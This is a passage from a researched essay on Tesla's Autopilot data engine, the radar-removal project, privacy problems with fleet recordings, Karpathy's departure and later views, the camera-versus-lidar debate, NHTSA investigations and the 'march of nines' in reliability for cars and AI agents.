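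At AI Day, Tesla said it had trained the networks in its cars on 300 million simulated images with almost half a billion labels. Algorithms generated most of the scenes, and the team used machine learning to find where the network failed and create more scenes like those. The team could also recreate a real failure in simulation from an auto-labeled clip and test later software on it.

Karpathy had discussed the limits of simulation at Autonomy Day. One is that a network can learn patterns that exist only in the simulator. Elluswamy said that with only four or five car models the network would memorize their sizes, so Tesla built a library of thousands of objects and imitated camera noise, blur and glare. Someone also has to think of a scene, or find it in real data, before it can be simulated. Simulation therefore added to the fleet recordings but could not replace them.

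### The radar-removal project

Tesla's largest publicly described test of the data engine was its 2021 project to replace the forward radar with vision. The network had to estimate the distance, speed and acceleration of other vehicles from video alone. Karpathy told the CVPR audience that Tesla had begun shipping cars without radar three weeks earlier. He argued that vision had become so much more precise that the radar was now adding noise (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*).

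The team wrote 221 triggers by hand. Some detected disagreement between two cameras or between camera and radar, and others detected scenes that engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel exits and cars with objects on the roof. In offline labeling, radar still helped to check the labels for the network that would replace it. The network went through seven rounds in shadow mode.

Karpathy and his colleagues gave two sets of totals for the project, two months apart:

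| | CVPR, June 2021 | AI Day, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 1 million videos of 10 seconds | 2.5 million clips |
| Labels | 6 billion labeled objects | over 10 billion labels |
| Storage | 1.5 petabytes | not stated |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the dataset may have grown over the summer or the speakers may have counted different things. The CVPR total averages 6,000 labeled objects per video, or about 17 in each image if the video has 36 images a second. It almost certainly counts the same car again in every image. The million videos add up to about 2,800 hours of driving, a modest amount for a fleet of Tesla's size, so the value of the collection depends on how well the triggers selected clips.

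In one example from AI Day, a truck dropped snow in front of a Tesla, and an early version of the network lost track of the car ahead. The team asked the fleet for similar scenes, and the auto-labeling system processed 10,000 clips within a week. Elluswamy estimated that people would have needed several months, and said the team repeated the exercise for about 200 conditions.

Dynamically Typed reports that the vision-only system had higher precision and recall than the combination of cameras and radar. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the system detects. Tesla made this comparison on its own data, and it doesn't establish whether removing the radar made the cars safer. The AI Day figures also call for some caution. Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving* pointed out that Musk had a strong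 incentive to exaggerate the company's progress, and described the event as a chance to show that the progress was real.

### The privacy of fleet recordings

The data engine sends recordings of public streets and private homes to Tesla, where people look at them. In its privacy notice of February 2022, quoted in a letter to Musk from US senators Markey and Blumenthal (2023), Tesla said that owners had to opt in, that camera recordings were limited to 30 seconds, and that they remained anonymous and not linked to the owner or the car. Karpathy's patent mentions similar protections, but only as options. Location data "may be anonymized", and the technique "may require" consent.

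Reuters reported in April 2023 that these safeguards had not prevented misuse. Nine former employees described groups of staff sharing customers' recordings over an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The recordings included footage of a naked man approaching a car and of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Seven of them said the software they used at work could show where a recording was made, which could reveal where an owner lived. Managers sometimes cracked down on sharing in public channels, but it continued in private chats. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

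Reuters stated the limits of its investigation. It contacted more than 300 former employees, and just over a dozen answered, all anonymously. It could not obtain any of the images or establish how common the sharing was, and some of the former employees said they had seen recordings shared only for legitimate work. Still, several people independently described the same practice, and their accounts of the location tool contradict the ordinary meaning of "anonymous".

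Some of the sensitive recordings had a technical purpose. Shadows and garden hoses made it hard for Autopilot to back out of garages, so labelers worked on videos from inside customers' garages. Tesla also needs location data to know which clips come from the same place before it can combine them. Removing the owner's name from a clip does little to protect their privacy if the location shows where they live. The length limit also seems inconsistent with AI Day, where Elluswamy described clips of 45 seconds to a minute that could come from customers' cars. The notice dates from six months after the talk, so the practice may have changed.

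A Tesla owner filed a proposed class action the day after the Reuters report (Mollman, 2023, *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations*). The senators asked Tesla who had access to the recordings and why its controls had failed. Owners who agreed to share video to improve the software did not clearly agree to let staff pass it around as entertainment, though some former employees felt that customers had given their consent. The pedestrians and neighbors in the video had not consented to any of this. Tesla could have kept the data engine while restricting access, hiding exact locations from labelers and recording who opened each clip.

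## The July 2022 departure and the later evidence

Karpathy went on leave seven months after AI Day. In a post on March 27, 2022, which Fortune (2022) reproduced, he wrote that he wanted to rest, travel and "re-sharpen" his "technical edge" after almost five years at Tesla. He also wrote that he was looking forward to having access to the company's robots and computing clusters again.

In late June, while Karpathy was away, Tesla closed an office in San Mateo, California, and laid off about 200 Autopilot workers. Ludlow and Hull (2022) reported in *Tesla lays off about 200 Autopilot workers and closes a California office*, citing unnamed sources, that most were paid by the hour and many were data labelers. Tesla kept expanding its labeling teams in Buffalo, New York, where the same job paid less. The layoffs therefore look more like a move to cheaper labor than an end to human labeling.

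Karpathy resigned on July 13. He said he had "no concrete plans" but wanted to return to technical work in AI, open source and education, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Autopilot Chief to Depart, Adding to Upheaval in Executive Ranks* (2022). His role passed to Ashok Elluswamy and Milan Kovac, directors who had both spoken at AI Day. *The chief brain behind Tesla's acclaimed self-driving program is out* (Hetzner, 2022) also quotes Karpathy's reminder that Autopilot had hundreds of strong engineers and that he "was only one part of that effort".

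He gave a fuller explanation that October on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In the transcript, *Andrej Karpathy*, he says he had drifted into the role of a corporate executive, with days full of meetings, and that he could do the job but didn't enjoy it. He also says that the team could run without him by then, that he found it hard to leave, and that he could imagine coming back to work on Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

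He also told Fridman that Tesla had no computer vision team when he arrived, only two people training deep networks on a workstation that sat by their legs. This is hard to reconcile with Lattner's claim, in his résumé, to credit for a major rewrite of the vision network in the months before. Two people could have done that rewrite, but both men had a stake in how their own contributions were seen.

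Commentators suspected other reasons. The investor Gary Black, whom Hetzner quotes, argued that Karpathy wouldn't leave if full self-driving were close. Electrek's *Andrej Karpathy considers coming back to Tesla to work on Optimus* pointed out that he could have asked for a more technical job at Tesla. None offered inside evidence. Black's inference is weak because Karpathy told Fridman that the problem was solvable but nobody could say when it would be solved, a view compatible with leaving at almost any time.

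### What his successors replaced

When Karpathy left, Tesla was still trying to merge its highway and city software into one system, and Musk had repeatedly postponed the release. The larger change came in early 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to Tesla's release notes, a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code.

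In the 2021 design, separate planning software used the vision network's description of the scene to choose a path. An end-to-end network turns camera images into steering and acceleration commands. During training, the error in those commands passes back through the whole network to the layers that process pixels, so the network learns whatever features help it drive well, including some that no engineer thought to label.

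Elluswamy explained the reasons in a talk at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025. One was that human preferences are hard to write as rules. A driver who meets a large puddle may briefly use the oncoming lane if it is empty, and a programmer would have to assign weights to both the splash and the risk. Another was that a fixed description of the scene discards information that the planner might need. For example, a list of object positions doesn't include whether birds on the road are about to cross or intend to stay there, which matters to a driver.

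Much of Karpathy's system survived this change. Tesla still relied on cameras and still used triggers to pick unusual clips from the fleet. The network could still output objects and a three-dimensional map of occupied space. In 2021 these outputs had been the planner's only information about the road, but engineers now used them mainly to help train the network and diagnose its behavior. Without the hand-written planner, there was no longer a clear boundary between a failure to see something and a bad decision about it.

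### The argument over cameras

Karpathy argued for using only cameras mostly because he thought other sensors burdened the organization. He told Fridman that each additional sensor needs suppliers, firmware and replacement parts, and can hold up the production line. Radar models also change over the years, so engineers have to record which type produced each piece of data and allow for the differences. All this takes attention away from vision, which a car needs anyway because people designed roads, signs and signals for eyes. He believed vision was also sufficient, since humans drive with it.

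He applied the same reasoning to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and to maps accurate to the centimeter. He thought a large fleet mattered far more than lidar, and he predicted that some competitors would drop it. Tesla had compared results with and without radar and found that the difference "was not massive". That comparison is the most relevant evidence he offered, but he gave no figures and didn't say how the radar performed in fog or glare, where it should help most.

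Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked on Google's early self-driving car project, argued the opposite in 4brad's *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*. He accepted that more sensors mean more work and that cameras might be enough one day. But he argued that lidar could already detect a large class of obstacles reliably, while nobody knew when cameras would match it. Humans drive by sight, he acknowledged, but their brains are far more capable than a car's computer. Jesse Levinson, co-founder and chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Zoox, told Templeton that good software can extract the useful signal from conflicting sensors. An expensive sensor is also easier to justify on a robotaxi than on a private car, because a robotaxi earns fares all day.

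Suppose that in fog the cameras miss one stopped car in 100 and a radar misses one in 10. If the misses are independent, the cameras and radar both miss only one in 1,000. Eight cameras don't give the same protection as a second kind of sensor, because fog affects all of them at once. But a car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle also brakes for the false alarms of both, which is the noise Karpathy wanted to remove. The benefit of radar depends on how often it is right when the cameras are wrong, and Tesla has not published that rate.

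Templeton reported that Tesla reduced some Autopilot features after it removed radar, and that a year later the system still had a lower top speed. Many owners also complained of more "phantom braking", in which the car slows for no good reason. If Karpathy's argument about noisy radar was right, removing radar should have reduced phantom braking, although owners' complaints can't show how often it happened.

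### Investigations, a verdict and Waymo's crash record

The regulator's findings on phantom braking favor Tesla. On July 2, 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The closure does not rule out that the cars sometimes braked without cause.

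On the same day, NHTSA pressed Tesla about crashes in poor visibility. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出"雷达拯救我们"文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report, describes an investigation of about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes with FSD engaged, one of them fatal. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view in these crashes. The investigation had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall.

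NHTSA also demanded everything connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had submitted earlier in the inquiry. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw value in radar, but it doesn't show who wrote the document, when, or what tests it drew on. The same report mentions private messages in which Musk conceded that high-resolution radar combined with vision would beat vision alone, but maintained that no available radar was good enough.

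These crashes are the critics' best public evidence, because they occurred in the conditions where cameras should be weakest. But nine crashes among millions of cars aren't enough to calculate a crash rate without the number of miles driven in fog and glare. They also don't show that radar would have prevented any of the crashes, since a car can slow down or return control to the driver when its cameras have a poor view. NHTSA was also examining Tesla's warnings, including a 2024 change that turned the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its sound.

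In October 2025 the agency opened another investigation, which has less to do with sensors. It covers 2.88 million cars and concerns traffic violations with FSD engaged, such as running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's report *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases a Tesla entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle. Radar and lidar can't detect the color of a traffic light, so neither would have solved this problem directly. The network may have misread the signal, or detected it correctly but failed to stop, and with an end-to-end design outsiders have little chance of telling which.

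In the best-known court case, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, and ordered it in August 2025 to pay about $243 million. A Model S on Autopilot had run through the end of a road and killed a woman while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The verdict bears on whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive and to limit where they could use the system. It isn't evidence against relying on cameras alone, because the car also had radar.

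Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps. The company's own studies have found that its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over similar distances in the same areas. This is strong evidence that Waymo's whole system works where the company runs it. But the studies can't measure lidar's contribution separately, because Waymo also differs from Tesla in its maps, its choice of streets and its remote staff.

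Tesla's figures for FSD can't be compared directly with Waymo's. A human supervises FSD and prevents some crashes the software would have caused, whereas a driverless Waymo has nobody at the wheel. Tesla owners use FSD across the country and on many highways, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets in areas it has mapped. Tesla's crash statistics have also relied heavily on signals such as airbag deployment, which miss many minor collisions. Its robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. They are a closer match to Waymo, as long as the figures separate trips with an employee on board from trips without one.

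In October 2025 Karpathy still expected the future of self-driving to look more like Tesla's approach, which he considered easier to scale, though he said he loved riding in Waymos. He argued that Waymo had few cars because they weren't yet economical, and that people in remote centers did more of the work than passengers realize. He admitted that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

### The march of nines

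Those remarks come from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy also described the main lesson he took from Tesla, that the work is a "march of nines" in which each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of effort. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo's predecessor had given him a flawless ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was nearly ready, but a decade later it was still far from finished.

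A system that succeeds 90 percent of the time has one nine, one at 99 percent has two, and one at 99.9 percent has three. In general, *n* nines mean a failure rate of 10⁻ⁿ. If the unit is a single drive, the numbers are:

| Reliability | Failures in 100,000 drives | Drives needed to record 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 100,000 |

A passenger on one demonstration ride can barely distinguish these systems. Even the first completes nine rides in ten, so a perfect trip is weak evidence that a product is ready. Each step in the table removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, so engineers need ten times as much driving to collect the same number of failures for training. It is therefore plausible that each nine takes the same amount of work only if engineers' ability to find failures improves just as quickly, which is the purpose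 of a growing fleet with good triggers. Karpathy offered the rule from experience, without measurements.

Karpathy estimated that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years, and said he wasn't sure which. He didn't say what counted as a success. He told Fridman that in 2017 a driver had to intervene three or four times on a highway trip from Palo Alto to San Francisco. Patel's rough figure for humans is one mistake every 400,000 miles. If success means completing a ten-mile drive without a mistake, a system with three nines fails about once every 10,000 miles. To match Patel's figure, it would have to become 40 times more reliable, succeeding on about 99.9975 percent of drives.

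### From cars to AI agents

Karpathy expected the same slow progress from AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. An agent that writes software can look impressive in a demonstration, but a mistake in production code can expose the personal data of millions of people. He therefore spoke of a "decade of agents" rather than a year of agents, and said that agents "just don't work" as replacements for employees.

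Patel objected that self-driving teams spent much of their time on perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start. He suggested that adapting such a model to a new job might be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't persuaded, because the models still had many gaps. But he agreed with Patel that adoption should be much faster, because a company can copy software far more cheaply than it can build cars.

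Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within weeks. In November 2025 he wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80 percent of it. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he attributed this to the models having crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". By March 2026 he said he had hardly typed a line of code since December, according to Fortune (2026).

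Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls this a complete reversal. Karpathy did reverse his view on whether agents were useful, and his October forecast proved much too slow for programming. The change weakens the march of nines less, because he still advised engineers to watch the agents "like a hawk" when the code matters. A tool that fails one time in ten can save a lot of work if someone checks the results. Autopilot was also useful under supervision, and the later nines matter most once nobody is checking.

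Karpathy's own plans have also changed since the interview with Patel. At the time, he was building an education company, Eureka Labs, and doubted that he could make a unique difference at a leading AI laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he joined such a laboratory, Anthropic, in May 2026. He works there on pre-training, the large training runs that give its Claude models their basic knowledge and abilities.
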